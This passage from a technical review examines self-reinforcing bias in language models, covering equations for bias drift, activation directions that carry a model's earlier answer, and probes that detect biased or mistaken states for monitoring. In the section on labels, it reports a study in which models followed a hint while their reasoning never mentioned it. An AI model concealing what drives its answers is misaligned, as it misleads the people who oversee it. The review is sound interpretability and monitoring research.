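The first term represents self-reinforcing bias, whose growth slows as $x$ approaches 1. The second represents safety training, which counteracts bias more strongly as severity rises. The constant $\gamma$ represents bias that arises without any earlier bias in the text, so it corresponds to $p_0$.

According to Carson, severity falls back towards 0 if $\beta$ is larger than $\alpha$. If $\alpha$ is larger, there is a critical threshold

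$$x_c = \frac{\alpha-\beta}{\alpha+\beta}$$

above which severity runs away towards 1. The equation doesn't actually behave like this. When $\gamma$ is close to 0, the drift is positive below about $\alpha/(\alpha+\beta)$ and negative above it. With $\alpha = 2$ and $\beta = 1$, the formula puts the threshold at 1/3, but severity rises from any starting point between 0 and 2/3, passes 1/3 without any change in direction, and settles near 2/3. With the two values swapped, it settles near 1/3 rather than near 0. Stronger safety training lowers the level gradually, and there is no point at which a small push makes the bias irreversible. For that, the drift would have to be negative just below the threshold and positive just above it, as in the example with two steady levels.

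Carson tested the equation only in simulations and did not fit it to the output of any language model. Carson acknowledges that fitting it would take controlled experiments and a reliable measure of severity. In the equation, the next change in severity depends only on the current severity, although a transformer can draw on any earlier token. The first-passage time, which is the time until severity first reaches a harmful level, is a useful idea even without this particular equation. A monitor would have to raise its alarm, and a correction would have to take effect, within that time.

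Five months later, *A Statistical Physics of Language Model Reasoning* (Carson and Reisizadeh, 2025) presented a related model that did use data. Its state is the final-layer activation at the end of each sentence. Carson and Reisizadeh collected about 40,000 transitions between sentences in eight open models and reduced each activation to 40 numbers, which captured about half the variation. A single linear rule explained 51% of the variance in the next state. A model that switched between four linear rules explained 68% on reasoning it had not been fitted to.

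They also fed misinformation to Llama-2-70B and Gemma-7B while the models reasoned for about 50 sentences. At each step they asked the model whether the false claim was true and computed a belief score, the probability of "true" divided by the combined probability of "true" and "false". Most scores were near 0 or 1. A version with three rules correctly predicted whether a run would end in belief or disbelief in 88% of cases for Llama and 85% for Gemma.

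A system with two steady levels would produce two peaks, but they could also appear if the models accepted some false claims and rejected others. Carson and Reisizadeh inserted the misinformation from outside, so their experiment doesn't show how much the models' own sentences contributed.

### Neural howlround

"Howlround" is a British word for the howl a loudspeaker makes when a microphone picks up its sound and sends it back through the amplifier. *'Neural howlround' in large language models* (Drake, 2025) uses the word for a bias that reinforces itself while a model is in use. Drake claims that some inputs gain too much weight, or "salience". The model then interprets new information through these inputs, which increases their weight again, until it can no longer take in anything that contradicts them. Drake distinguishes this from model collapse, the degradation that can occur when developers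 train models on model-written text.

The evidence comes from two ChatGPT conversations. Drake had reached the length limit of an earlier chat on subjects including recursion, warp drives and the self. He uploaded its text to a ChatGPT project, added an instruction to "build on" it, and started two new chats. In one, ChatGPT brought nearly every subject back to recursion. In the other, ChatGPT reported a message from the old chat, which could not have sent one, and later froze after each input until Drake reopened the window. Both chats recovered immediately when he removed the file and the instruction.

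Drake suspects that ChatGPT received the instruction again with every message. If so, the repeated instruction alone may explain why the chats returned to recursion, without a loop. The quick recovery after the file was removed also suggests this. The chats' own earlier replies would still have been there, so a bias sustained mainly by those replies should have faded more slowly. A better test would have kept the file and deleted the replies.

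After the recovery, Drake asked both chats to describe what had happened, and they used similar images, such as a hall of mirrors. He considers whether this reflects the tendencies of the underlying language model, but argues that the similarity is evidence of a shared internal failure. But the chats were not independent, because they came from the same service, had read the same file, and had been part of an attempt to pass messages between them.

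### What the damping rule does

Drake's remedy is an "attenuator" that acts on an overweighted topic while the model is running, ideally before the topic takes over. It multiplies the topic's weight $W$ by a correction:

$$W_{\text{new}} = W(1-\beta)$$

This $\beta$ has nothing to do with Carson's. A value between 0 and 1 reduces the weight, and a negative value increases it. Drake computes $\beta$ from three parts: an exponential decay, a function $\phi$ and a logarithmic damping term. Adjustable gates and scale factors control when and how strongly they act. With the constant $\gamma$ and all scale factors at 1 and the gates fully open, the formula in the version of April 2025 comes to

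$$\beta(W) = e^{-W} + \ln\!\left(\frac{2}{W}-2\right) + \ln(1+W)$$

The middle term, $\phi$, falls below zero when $W$ exceeds 2/3 and decreases without limit as $W$ approaches 1, while the other two terms barely change.

| $W$ | Decay | $\phi$ | Log damping | $\beta$ | New $W$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 0.497 | −0.154 | 0.531 | 0.873 | 0.09 |
| 0.80 | 0.449 | −0.693 | 0.588 | 0.344 | 0.52 |
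| 0.85 | 0.427 | −1.041 | 0.615 | 0.001 | 0.85 |
| 0.90 | 0.407 | −1.504 | 0.642 | −0.456 | 1.31 |

At these settings, the rule strengthens the topics it should weaken. If "panic attack" had a weight of 0.9 in the triage case and "blood clot" had 0.7, one correction would raise the weight of "panic attack" to 1.31 and lower that of "blood clot" to 0.09. A second correction would make the weight of "blood clot" negative. It could not be computed for "panic attack", because the formula would involve the logarithm of a negative number.

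Other settings give better results. With $\phi$ at a tenth of its strength, $\beta$ at 0.9 would be about 0.90, although it would still turn negative extremely close to 1. The gates may also be meant to keep the rule from acting on low weights. Drake warns that a high value of one timing parameter could reinforce dominant concepts, and calls the attenuator a theoretical construct that still needs testing. But the paper claims that the rule can free a model locked into near-total certainty, and the sign of $\phi$ causes the most trouble in that case.

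It is also unclear what $W$ would be in a transformer. Drake refers to parts such as a "Salience Mapping Network" and an "Entropy Stabilisation Layer", which the standard architecture doesn't have. The trained weights stay fixed while the model answers, and no layer stores a single number for each topic's importance. The activations, which *Chaos in reason* (2026) calls the hidden state, do change at each step.

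The best match for the damped quantity is probably the component of an activation along a direction that represents the topic. Multiplying that component by $1-\beta$ removes it when $\beta$ is 1, as ablation does, and weakens it when $\beta$ is between 0 and 1. Researchers would first have to find the right direction and show that it influences the decision. Attention weights fit less well because each head has its own set, and the weights in a set add up to 1, so none could rise to 1.31. A belief score like Carson and Reisizadeh's is easier to interpret, but it measures the model's output, so changing the score would not change the state that produced that output.

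Drake was right to ask whether a model could detect a growing bias while running and weaken it before it dominates the answer. Drake also asked whether outside observers could measure the correction's effect, and whether it would work across models and tasks. Researchers have since tested activation edits that apply only when a signal triggers them. One method, in *Fairness Evaluation and Inference Level Mitigation in LLMs* (2025), computes a bias signal at every turn and temporarily masks selected neurons.

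## Where a model's earlier answer is stored and read

To work, Drake's damping rule would need a direction in the activations that is known to influence the decision. Armstrong looks for such a direction in a narrow case, the influence of a model's one-word answer on its answer to the next question. His experiment doesn't test for social bias.

### Two conversations that differ in one word

Armstrong wrote six yes/no questions for each of four categories: activities, foods, animals and social groups. Each category has 30 entities, such as chess, tomatoes, penguins and politicians. He asked every pair of questions about an entity in both orders, which makes 30 ordered pairs per entity and 3,600 in total.

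Armstrong starts each conversation with a system prompt (standing instructions to the model) that directs the model to answer in one word, as a randomly selected adult taking an opinion survey. He then adds the first question, a "Yes" or "No" presented as the model's own answer, and the second question. He records the probabilities the model gives "Yes" and "No" as its next word.

The 22 models have between 0.5 billion and 72 billion parameters and come from the Qwen, Llama, Gemma and Mistral families. Nineteen are instruction-tuned, meaning their developers trained them further to follow instructions and hold a conversation. The other three are base models, which lack that training.

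Armstrong measures answers in log-odds, the natural logarithm of the probability of "Yes" divided by the probability of "No". The coupling $\kappa$ of two questions is the log-odds of the second answer after a first "Yes", minus its log-odds after a first "No":

$$\kappa = \ell_{\text{Yes}} - \ell_{\text{No}}$$

Suppose the first question is "Is chess a sport?" The probabilities in this table are invented.

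| Second question | "Yes" after a first "Yes" | "Yes" after a first "No" | Log-odds | Coupling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is chess physically demanding? | 30% | 10% | −0.85 and −2.20 | +1.35 |
| Is chess mainly a hobby? | 40% | 60% | −0.41 and +0.41 | −0.81 |

Coupling is positive when a first "Yes" makes a second "Yes" more likely, and negative when it makes one less likely. Both results in the table make sense, because calling chess a sport fits better with finding it demanding than with calling it mainly a hobby.

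In 21 of the 22 models, changing the first answer moved the probability of a second "Yes" by 6 to 22 percentage points on average. The exception was Qwen3-0.6B, where it moved by 71 points and the coupling was positive for every pair. In 15 of the 19 instruction-tuned models, negative coupling was more common than positive.

The meaning of the questions can't explain all of the negative coupling. In about a third of the pairs, both questions are about favourable qualities, for example whether most lawyers are honest and whether they are trustworthy. Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 had positive coupling in only 12% of pairs, so a "Yes" to one favourable quality must often have made a "Yes" to another less likely. Self-commitment therefore includes contrast between answers as well as consistency.

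Large couplings don't always change the answer either. An increase in the probability of "Yes" from 99% to 99.9% is a coupling of 2.3, larger than either example in the table, but the model would answer "Yes" both times. In two-thirds of the test pairs for the instruction-tuned models, the model gave its answer to the second question a probability of at least 99% when asked that question alone. In *Auditing Question-Order Effects in Large Language Models with the QQ Equality*, Kang (2026) found almost no uncertainty in Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507's forced yes/no answers for 17 of 18 question pairs, and warns against treating such probabilities as the spread of opinion in a survey.

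### The commitment direction

At each layer $l$, Armstrong subtracts the activation at the answer token "No" from the activation at the answer token "Yes":

$$d_q(l) = h_l(\text{Yes};q) - h_l(\text{No};q)$$

He calls this the commitment direction of the question $q$. He then compares the directions of two questions by cosine similarity, which is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite.

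Pairs with more similar directions had higher coupling. Spearman's $\rho$, which is 1 when two rankings agree perfectly and 0 when they are unrelated, was between 0.43 and 0.85 across models and was generally higher in larger ones. Each direction comes from a conversation containing only its own question, so Armstrong could roughly predict how the answer about sport would affect the answer about hobbies before putting the two questions in the same conversation.

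The correlation could arise because questions with similar wording have similar directions and similar answers. After Armstrong controlled for the similarity of the text and of the model's activations before it answered, $\rho$ fell to between 0.27 and 0.68. Twelve models with random weights mostly showed almost no correlation.

Cosine similarities can mislead in this kind of work. Lee (2026), in *Room to Reconsider*, found a similarity of 0.785 between a direction for abandoning right answers and one for correcting wrong ones. Shuffling the labels should have removed any real relationship, but the similarity was still between 0.6 and 0.9. Armstrong's result is less exposed to this problem because it depends on how the similarities rank the pairs, not on how high any one similarity is.

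A model has dozens of layers, and one may score best by luck. Armstrong therefore used half of the entities to select layers, attention heads and directions, and the other half to measure the results. He repeated this with three separate groups of 40 entities. The tests use new entities but repeat the same questions, so each set of 600 test pairs contains only 120 combinations of questions.

### Patching and ablation

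A correlation doesn't show that the model uses the direction, so Armstrong tested this with patching, which copies part of one run's activations into another. He took the conversation with "No" and added $d_q$ at the answer token in one layer, so that from that layer upwards the token had the activation of a "Yes". If the second answer then shifts as much as it would after a real "Yes", the patch reproduces the whole coupling between the two answers.

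Patching the "No" worked in the lowest layers. In higher layers the patch had less and less effect, because later tokens had already taken information from the unpatched "No" in the layers below. The effect fell steeply in the Qwen models and gradually in the others. Armstrong calls the layers where it falls the readout band.

He then tried to remove the influence. He averaged the commitment directions of all the questions into a single shared direction $g$ for each layer, and applied mean-ablation to it. For an activation $h$ and a direction $u$ of length 1, the rule is

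$$h \leftarrow h - \big((h\cdot u) - m\big)\,u$$

The product $h \cdot u$ measures how far the activation extends along the direction. The rule replaces this value with $m$, its average on ordinary Wikipedia text, and doesn't change the part of the activation at right angles to the direction. After the edit, the activations in the "Yes" and "No" conversations no longer differ along $g$.

Ablating $g$ throughout the readout band left at most 15% of the coupling in any model. When Armstrong grouped the pairs by how confident the model was in its second answer, at most 17% remained in any group. Because any edit might disrupt the model enough to weaken the coupling, he also ablated a random direction in the same layers as a control. This left between 75% and 106% of the coupling.

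The direction also works across topics. In a separate test, Armstrong calculated $g$ from three categories and used it on the fourth. For example, the direction for chess came from questions about foods, animals and social groups. In most models, the part of $d_q$ along this $g$ carried most of what a patch could at the layer he tested. The part specific to the question carried no more than 16% of the coupling in any model.

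Ablating $g$ only at the answer token, in one layer, left between 16% and 88% of the coupling in the instruction-tuned models, so the results don't show that the first answer is stored in one place that an edit could erase. The stronger result required editing every token, including those of the second question, where the model is forming its new answer. The direction may therefore partly represent "yes" as opposed to "no" in general, and comparison with a random direction can't rule this out.

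### The heads that read the answer

Each layer has many attention heads, each with its own weights, so different heads can draw on different earlier tokens. Armstrong ranked the heads by their estimated contribution to the coupling. He then copied the outputs of the top ten from the "Yes" conversation into the "No" conversation and measured how much of the coupling this reproduced.

In the three smallest instruction-tuned models and the three base models, ten heads reproduced 106% to 144% of the influence. These figures exceed 100% because the other heads had the opposite effect. The share was 41% to 79% in instruction-tuned models with 7 to 9 billion parameters and 28% to 40% in the two largest. Some decline is unsurprising because ten heads are a smaller part of a larger model, but it means switching off a handful of heads would not remove the influence in a large model.

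Persuasion by a user may depend on fewer attention heads. According to *How LLMs Are Persuaded* (2026), a few "decision heads" mostly copy whichever answer option they attend to, and a persuasive message works mainly by redirecting their attention. A tool designed to block this redirection might not stop a model's own earlier answer from influencing it.

Results about attention heads are also hard to reproduce for social bias. *What Does a Bias Head Measure?* (2026) found that ablating sets of supposed bias heads in Qwen-2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B reduced unfair answers no more than ablating randomly chosen heads from the same layers. Armstrong did compare his heads with ten random ones, which carried at most 10% of the coupling.

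The same heads may have opposite effects under different prompts. When Armstrong told Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 that it was a helpful assistant, the share of pairs with positive coupling rose from 12% to 81%. The ten heads that had carried the coupling under the survey prompt now pushed the second answer the other way and accounted for −70% of the coupling. In the other five models he tested with both prompts, the top ten heads kept the same sign and carried 52% to 88% of the coupling.

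The effect also depends on whether the model has been instruction-tuned. Armstrong added a step of fixed size along $g$ and recorded how the second answer moved. A step towards "Yes" made a second "Yes" less likely for 0%, 0% and 21% of questions in the three base models, and for 14%, 49% and 43% in their instruction-tuned versions. A monitor that reads only the strength of the commitment direction therefore can't show which way that direction will push the next decision. Somebody would have to measure the effect for each model and system prompt, and probably for each question.

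### The attention sink and the cost of ablation

Armstrong tested whether removing the unwanted influence damaged the models' other abilities, partly by measuring perplexity, which is higher when a model predicts ordinary text poorly. Ablating $g$ at every token raised perplexity by at most 8% in 14 of the 19 instruction-tuned models. But in Gemma-2-27B, it multiplied perplexity by 15 and lowered the model's score on the MMLU knowledge questions by 23 percentage points.

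Nearly all of this damage came from the first token in the text. Many models direct a large share of their attention to this token regardless of its content, so researchers call it an attention sink. A head's attention weights must add up to 1, even when no token is relevant. One view is that the first token serves as a neutral place to put this weight. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) describes another view, that the model uses the token to hold information for later.

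Researchers discovered the sink when they tried to save memory by dropping the oldest tokens from a long text. Perplexity jumped by orders of magnitude once the first few tokens were gone, and keeping the first four brought it back down. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) traces the sink to one layer, where the first token's activation suddenly becomes very large and points in almost the same direction for every input. Later layers depend on this nearly constant activation, so an ablation that sets part of it to the average for ordinary tokens interferes with them.

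The first token can't contain the model's answer, though. Each token attends only to itself and earlier tokens, so, as *Understanding the Failure Modes of Transformers* (2025) points out, no other token ever updates the first one. Armstrong could therefore leave it unedited without preserving any trace of the "Yes" or "No". When the first token was left unedited, perplexity rose by at most 1.3% in 18 of the 19 models, and the ablation still removed at least 86% of the coupling in all 19.

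| Model | Perplexity increase, every token edited | Perplexity increase, first token spared | Coupling left, first token spared | Standalone answers unchanged, first token spared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-27B | 1,440% | 10.1% | 0% | 94% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 86% | 0.3% | 13% | 60% |
| Qwen3-32B | 81% | 0.2% | 14% | 95% |
| Qwen3-4B | 44% | 1.3% | 5% | 66% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 15% | 0.3% | 7% | 91% |
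| Other 14 models | up to 8% | up to 1% | up to 13% | 78–99% |

It is less clear why the edit damaged some models so much more than others before Armstrong stopped editing the first token. The best predictor of the damage was how closely $g$ lined up with the direction in which activations vary most on ordinary text. How far the edit moved the first token did not predict the damage.

The last column of the table shows a side effect of the ablation that perplexity does not measure. Armstrong asked each question with no earlier answer that could influence the reply, and checked whether the ablation changed it. The ablation reversed 34% of answers in Qwen3-4B, 40% in Qwen3-1.7B and 22% in the smaller Qwen2.5-0.5B. Yet the two Qwen3 models predicted ordinary text almost as well as before and did slightly better on MMLU. In these models, $g$ evidently contributes to the general choice between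 "yes" and "no", so removing it does more than cancel the influence of an earlier answer. Anyone planning to use such an edit in triage would have to test it on the triage decisions themselves.

### From one-word answers to longer conversations

Armstrong's paper is a preprint by a single author, and its questions are short judgements in a simulated survey. A graded answer, such as a triage level, may not have a single direction of this kind. Armstrong also chose the first answers himself, including some the model would never have given. An answer that a model reaches on its own might be stored differently.

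The design also doesn't show whether self-commitment depends on the first answer being presented as the model's own. Every first answer appears in the model's turn, and the same word from a user might have had the same effect. Nam and colleagues found that opinions labelled as the assistant's had more influence than a user's, but they measured only output.

Armstrong also switched off the Qwen3 models' thinking mode, which had protected them from their own earlier errors in the running-total task. It is still unknown whether reasoning would weaken the commitment direction or lead the model to ignore it.

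Other experiments support the idea that an answer leaves information for later tokens to use. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?* (2026) studies how models state their confidence in an answer. The researchers blocked attention between chosen tokens and found that the model gathers information from the answer tokens, stores it at the first token after the answer and retrieves it when stating its confidence. This information goes beyond the probabilities of the answer's tokens. So although the written guess of a panic attack omits the model's 55% confidence, some assessment of the guess may remain in nearby activations.

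Such a trace may appear only late. *Hidden Commitment* (2026) gave models two contradictory documents and looked for a direction that showed which one the model would use in its answer. In both Qwen and Gemma, the direction separated the two cases almost perfectly while the model was producing its answer. In Qwen, the signal was much weaker at the end of the prompt, before the answer began. A monitor that relied on the clear signal would therefore give little advance warning.

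In *Mitigating Conversational Inertia in Multi-Turn Agents*, Wan, Cao and colleagues (2026) studied longer runs in which agents read back replies they had written themselves. Tokens in a new reply attended unusually strongly to tokens near the same position in earlier replies (the tenth token to those around the tenth position, for example), as would be expected if the agent were using its old replies as a template. As the conversation grew, attention to the agent's own replies increased, while attention to the user's messages stayed about the same.

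When Wan and colleagues cut the history back to the latest turn every time it reached twelve turns, this matching attention fell by 7%. Qwen3-8B averaged 69% on eight agent tasks with the shortened history, compared with 54% with the full history. They also trained the model to prefer the actions it chose with a short history over those it chose with a long one, which raised its score to 72.5% but barely helped Llama-3.1-8B.

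These are real multi-step runs, so they resemble a self-reinforcing loop more closely than Armstrong's pairs do, but they provide weaker evidence about the mechanism. Wan and colleagues measured attention without editing it, and averaged it over all the heads in the last layer. Cutting the history also removes old observations and shortens the text, either of which could improve the score.

### Commitment to a right answer

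Coupling between a model's earlier and later answers is a bias only when the earlier answer shifts the later one more than it should. A person who has decided that chess is a sport should take that into account when asked whether it is a game, and reasoning in steps would be pointless if earlier conclusions had no effect on later ones. Armstrong himself warns that removing the coupling may be undesirable in tasks that require consistency.

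In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) measured how much more confident a model becomes when it can see its own earlier answer. They asked models to choose between two latitudes for a city, then asked for a final choice, with the first answer either visible or replaced by "xx". A model's own answer contains no new information about the city, so seeing it should not make the model more confident. Gemma-3-12B's confidence was almost perfectly calibrated when the answer was hidden, but about 21 percentage points too high when it was visible. By the definition used for a monitor, this is a bias even when the answer is right, because an irrelevant feature of the text has shifted the model's confidence.

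The model did more than copy its earlier answer. In an easier task, choosing which of two numbers was even, it abandoned its own correct answers only 8.8% of the time, but when Kumaran and colleagues replaced a correct answer with the wrong one, it abandoned the replacement 74.5% of the time. By contrast, *Breaking Contextual Inertia* (2026) reports that models in multi-turn conversations stuck to their earlier reasoning about equally strongly whether it was good or bad.

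Excess confidence in a right answer does no harm until new evidence arrives, and even then it can offset another error. When a supposed second model disagreed with Gemma's answer, Gemma changed its mind in 85% of cases if its first answer was hidden and in 39% if it was visible. The higher rate came from an overreaction to the advice. Compared with an ideal reasoner, Gemma was 30 points underconfident in its original choice when that choice was hidden and 9 points overconfident when it was visible. Hiding the first answer to remove the overconfidence would therefore have made Gemma's confidence less accurate.

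Lee found a similar trade-off when a user responded to an answer with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" Lee steered Qwen3-4B along a direction that separated right answers the model kept from those it gave up. The share of right answers it abandoned fell from 6.1% to zero, but the share of wrong answers it corrected also fell, from 13.8% to 1.5%, and overall accuracy did not change. Lee did not let the model reason before its second answer in this test.

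Whether it helps to make a model reconsider depends on how often it was right to begin with. If its accuracy is $a$, and it corrects a share $c$ of its wrong answers and spoils a share $k$ of its right ones, accuracy changes by

$$\Delta = (1-a)c - ak$$

When Qwen3-4B reconsidered its MMLU answers with up to 1,024 tokens per reply, it corrected 43.2% of its wrong answers and changed 13.6% of its right ones to wrong. This raised its accuracy by 5.7 points, from a starting level of 66%. With only 96 tokens, it corrected far fewer answers and lost 1.3 points. At the rates measured with the longer replies, reconsidering improves any model whose initial accuracy is below 76%, but a triage model that starts at 90% would lose about 8 points.

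Lee tried to weaken Qwen3-4B's commitment to an answer only when the answer was wrong. The method steered the model towards keeping answers that a probe judged to be right and, in some versions, towards changing the others. It gained at most 0.4 points using the probes, which scored a right answer above a wrong one up to 81% of the time. With perfect knowledge of which answers were right, it would have gained 6.9 points.

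## Training probes to recognise a biased or mistaken state

Corrections like Lee's, which should apply only to biased or mistaken answers, need a probe that can recognise those answers. How well a probe does this depends largely on what its training labels mean and how early it can give a reading.

### How a probe is built

To train a probe for a bias, researchers usually start with pairs of prompts that differ only in a feature that should not affect the decision. They run the model on each prompt and record the activation at a chosen token and layer. They often choose the last token of the prompt, where attention can bring in information from all the earlier tokens.

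In the triage case, the pairs could be nurses' notes with and without the patient's remark about a dreadful week at work. Each activation in this invented example has only two numbers, while each one in Llama-3.3-70B has 8,192.

| Patient | Activation with the remark | Score | Activation without it | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (4, 1) | 11 | (1, 2) | 1 |
| 2 | (5, 3) | 12 | (2, 4) | 2 |
| 3 | (6, 2) | 16 | (3, 3) | 6 |

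The simplest probe uses the difference between the two groups' average activations. For $N$ pairs, this mean-difference direction is

$$v = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} h_i^{\text{bias}} - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} h_i^{\text{ctrl}}$$

The averages are (5, 2) and (2, 3), so $v$ is (3, −1). The score of an activation $h$ is the product $v \cdot h$, which is three times the first number minus the second. The average scores are 13 with the remark and 3 without it, and a threshold halfway between them, at 8, separates the two groups.

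The other common method, logistic regression, finds weights $w$ and a constant $b$ that turn an activation into a probability:

$$P(\text{biased} \mid h) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(w\cdot h+b)}}$$

Training adjusts $w$ and $b$ to make the correct labels as probable as possible. With $w = (1.5, -0.5)$ and $b = -4$, the boundary is the same as before, and an activation with a score of 9 has a 62% probability of being biased. The mean difference ignores how widely the activations scatter, while logistic regression can give less weight to a number that varies a lot for unrelated reasons.

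Perfect accuracy on the training examples is very little evidence that a probe works. With 8,192 numbers per activation and only a few hundred examples, some boundary will almost always separate the two groups, even if the labels are random. Researchers therefore test the probe on examples they kept out of training. In *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, Han, Kim and Jeon (2026) trained a large probe that reached 96% accuracy on its training examples, but none of their probes in that test got above 19% on new examples, where guessing would give about 18%.

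Suppose the triage probe is tested on two new patients. Their activations score 9 and 7 with the remark, and 5 and 2 without it. The threshold of 8 misses the 7, so accuracy is 75%. But both activations with the remark score higher than both without it. Researchers measure this separation with the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen positive example scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one. The AUC is 1 here, and guessing would give 0.5. A probe with a high AUC can still make mistakes in use, because a monitor needs a threshold fixed in advance.

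### What the CogBias probes classify

*CogBias* tests probes for four families of bias in Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B. The researchers used between 214 and 3,000 pairs of prompts per family and recorded the last token's activation at all 80 layers of each model. They trained logistic-regression probes on 80% of the pairs and tested them on the rest, never splitting a pair between the two sets. Mean accuracy was 97.8%.

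| Family | Example of the bias | Mean probe accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Judgement | An irrelevant figure shifts an estimate | 99.8% |
| Information processing | The preferred product depends on which comes first | 98.2% |
| Social | A stereotype fills a gap in an ambiguous story | 93.9% |
| Response | The model favours the first option in a list | 99.2% |

The two prompts in a pair contain the same task but different guidance. In the judgement family, one prompt contains guidance that similar past cases "often provide reliable indicators of future performance", and the other contains guidance that they don't. The labels record which guidance the prompt contained, not whether the model's answer was biased. A probe trained on the patient's remark about work would have the same weakness, since it could learn to detect the remark even if it didn't affect the triage level.

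The researchers had already found a cruder version of this problem. In their first design, only the unbiased prompt contained an instruction, such as to think carefully and rely on objective facts. Probes were more than 99% accurate even at layer 0, where the model has done almost no processing, so the researchers concluded that the probes were detecting the instruction. They argued that if the probes were detecting a real representation of bias, their accuracy would rise in deeper layers, vary between types of bias and carry over to other models.

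In the new design, both prompts mention the same heuristic (mental shortcut) and contain guidance with the same structure and number of tokens. The researchers argue that the probes can therefore no longer be detecting the presence of an instruction. They also point out that psychologists define availability bias, for example, as inappropriately treating ease of recall as evidence, and only one of the prompts encourages this.

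This rules out a probe that only detects whether an instruction is present, but not one that detects its content. The new probes don't clearly pass the paper's own tests either. In the judgement family, accuracy averaged 99.8% over 80 layers, so it can't have been below about 85% at any layer. This is hard to reconcile with a bias that forms gradually with depth. The paper also reports that directions from distant layers became less similar after the redesign, but the average similarities it gives, 0.18 and 0.14 before and "below 0.3" after, don't show a drop.

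Probes trained on one model did no better than chance on the other (49.7%), and the two models' bias directions were almost at right angles, with a mean cosine similarity of 0.01. Two random directions with 8,192 numbers typically have a similarity within about 0.01 of zero. These results are weak evidence about whether the models represent bias differently, because each model's training determines what its 8,192 numbers represent. The 500th number in Llama has no particular connection with the 500th in Qwen, so the directions could look unrelated even if both models represented a bias in the same way.

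The paper's behavioural results are another reason not to use the guidance as a label for bias. In the first set of prompts, the instruction meant to reduce bias lowered accuracy on judgement tasks by 4.4 percentage points. On hyperbolic discounting, the tendency to overvalue immediate rewards, accuracy fell from 43% to 22%. A probe trained on labels based on that instruction would have learned to classify the less accurate condition as unbiased.

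The researchers also applied their probes to each token as the models wrote their answers, using 50 prompts per family. In Llama, the AUC was 1.00 for social biases but only 0.52 for response biases, even though the response-bias probe was almost perfect at the end of the prompt. A probe that works before an answer begins may therefore fail while the model is writing it. The labels in this test came from the guidance, which stayed in the context throughout, so the high scores don't show that a bias developed during the answer.

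### Labels based on what the model does

A better label would record whether the irrelevant feature changed the model's answer. Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026), in *Catching rationalization in the act*, asked Qwen3-8B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-3-4B multiple-choice questions with and without a hint that favoured one option. Suppose the hint favours B. They label the run "motivated" if the model answers A without the hint and B with it, "aligned" if it answers B both times, and "resistant" if it answers A both times.

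The distinction between motivated and aligned runs is useful because both end in the same answer, and only a comparison with the unhinted run shows whether the hint changed it. A monitor in use would have only the hinted run, so it would have to infer from the activations what the model would have answered without the hint.

Mirtaheri and Belkin trained a non-linear probe on activations recorded before the model had written any reasoning. The probe distinguished motivated runs from the other two kinds with an AUC of 0.65 to 0.82, depending on the model, the set of questions and the type of hint. This result is much weaker than the near-perfect accuracy in *CogBias*, but the task is closer to what a monitor has to do.

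The probe may partly be detecting the model's uncertainty, since a hint should change an answer more easily when the model has no strong preference. To test this, researchers could match motivated and aligned runs on the model's confidence without the hint, then check whether the probe still distinguishes them.

A separate probe, trained to recover which option the hint had named, was more than 86% accurate at the end of the reasoning in Qwen and Gemma, even though none of the reasoning mentioned the hint. Accuracy was also high when the model had rejected the hinted option. A label based on the prompt can therefore be misleading, because a potentially biasing cue can be easy to read from activations even when it did not determine the answer.

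The probe's accuracy also depended on when in the reasoning it was applied. In one middle layer of Qwen, it identified which option was attributed to an expert with 99% accuracy at the start of the reasoning and 95% at the end, but in between its accuracy fell close to the 25% expected from guessing. Someone who checked the probe only in the middle of the reasoning could wrongly conclude that the model had discarded the hint.

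One type of hint was an answer planted in an earlier assistant turn, and the model had to explain that answer. This hint produced a larger number of motivated runs than an expert's suggestion or an answer marked by the prompt's formatting. It resembles one step of a loop in which a model reads back its own guess.

### Predicting a mistake before it appears

A probe can also learn to recognise mistakes, whatever caused them. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right*, studied reasoning models that often reach an answer, write "wait" or "alternatively", and try again. They divided the reasoning into chunks that each ended in an intermediate answer, and had Gemini 2.0 Flash judge whether it was correct. The probe received $e$, the last-layer activation at the chunk's last token, and calculated

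$$p = \sigma\big(\mathrm{ReLU}(eW_1+b_1)W_2+b_2\big)$$

Here $p$ is the probability that the answer is right, $\sigma$ is the function logistic regression uses to produce a probability, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Many of the best-performing probes left out the ReLU step, which makes them equivalent to logistic regression.

For R1-Distill-Llama-8B, the probe's AUC at the end of a chunk was 0.84 on mathematics problems from the MATH dataset and 0.67 on logic puzzles. Its probabilities on MATH were also well calibrated, differing from the actual share of right answers by an average of 3 percentage points.

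To find out how early a mistake can be detected, Zhang and colleagues trained another probe on activations from the ends of paragraphs within each chunk. The table gives its accuracy on MATH. The lead times are rough estimates based on the average chunk length of 615 tokens, because Zhang and colleagues measured position in paragraphs rather than tokens.

| Position in the chunk | Accuracy | Tokens left before the intermediate answer |
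|---|---|---|
| 10% | 65% | about 550 |
| 50% | 69% | about 310 |
| 95% | 74% | about 30 |
| Peak, near the end | 79% | close to 0 |

About 77% of this model's intermediate answers on MATH were correct. If a similar share of the test examples were correct, labelling every answer correct would have been more accurate than the probe until near the end, but would have caught no mistakes. Zhang and colleagues gave extra weight to the rarer wrong answers in training, so the probe may have caught many mistakes while raising some false alarms, but the accuracies alone don't show how many of each.

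Zhang and colleagues used the probe's scores at the end of each chunk to decide when to stop the reasoning. Stopping once the probe gave an intermediate answer at least an 85% probability of being correct saved about 24% of the tokens and lowered accuracy only from 88.6% to 88.2%. With a slightly lower threshold, accuracy was 87.4%, compared with about 82.5% when they stopped after a fixed number of answers and used a similar number of tokens.

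The lead times in the table end at the next intermediate answer, which may come well before the final decision. In triage, a monitor might therefore have more time than the table suggests before the nurse sees a level, but it would have less time to keep a wrong guess out of the text.

### Reading the final answer early

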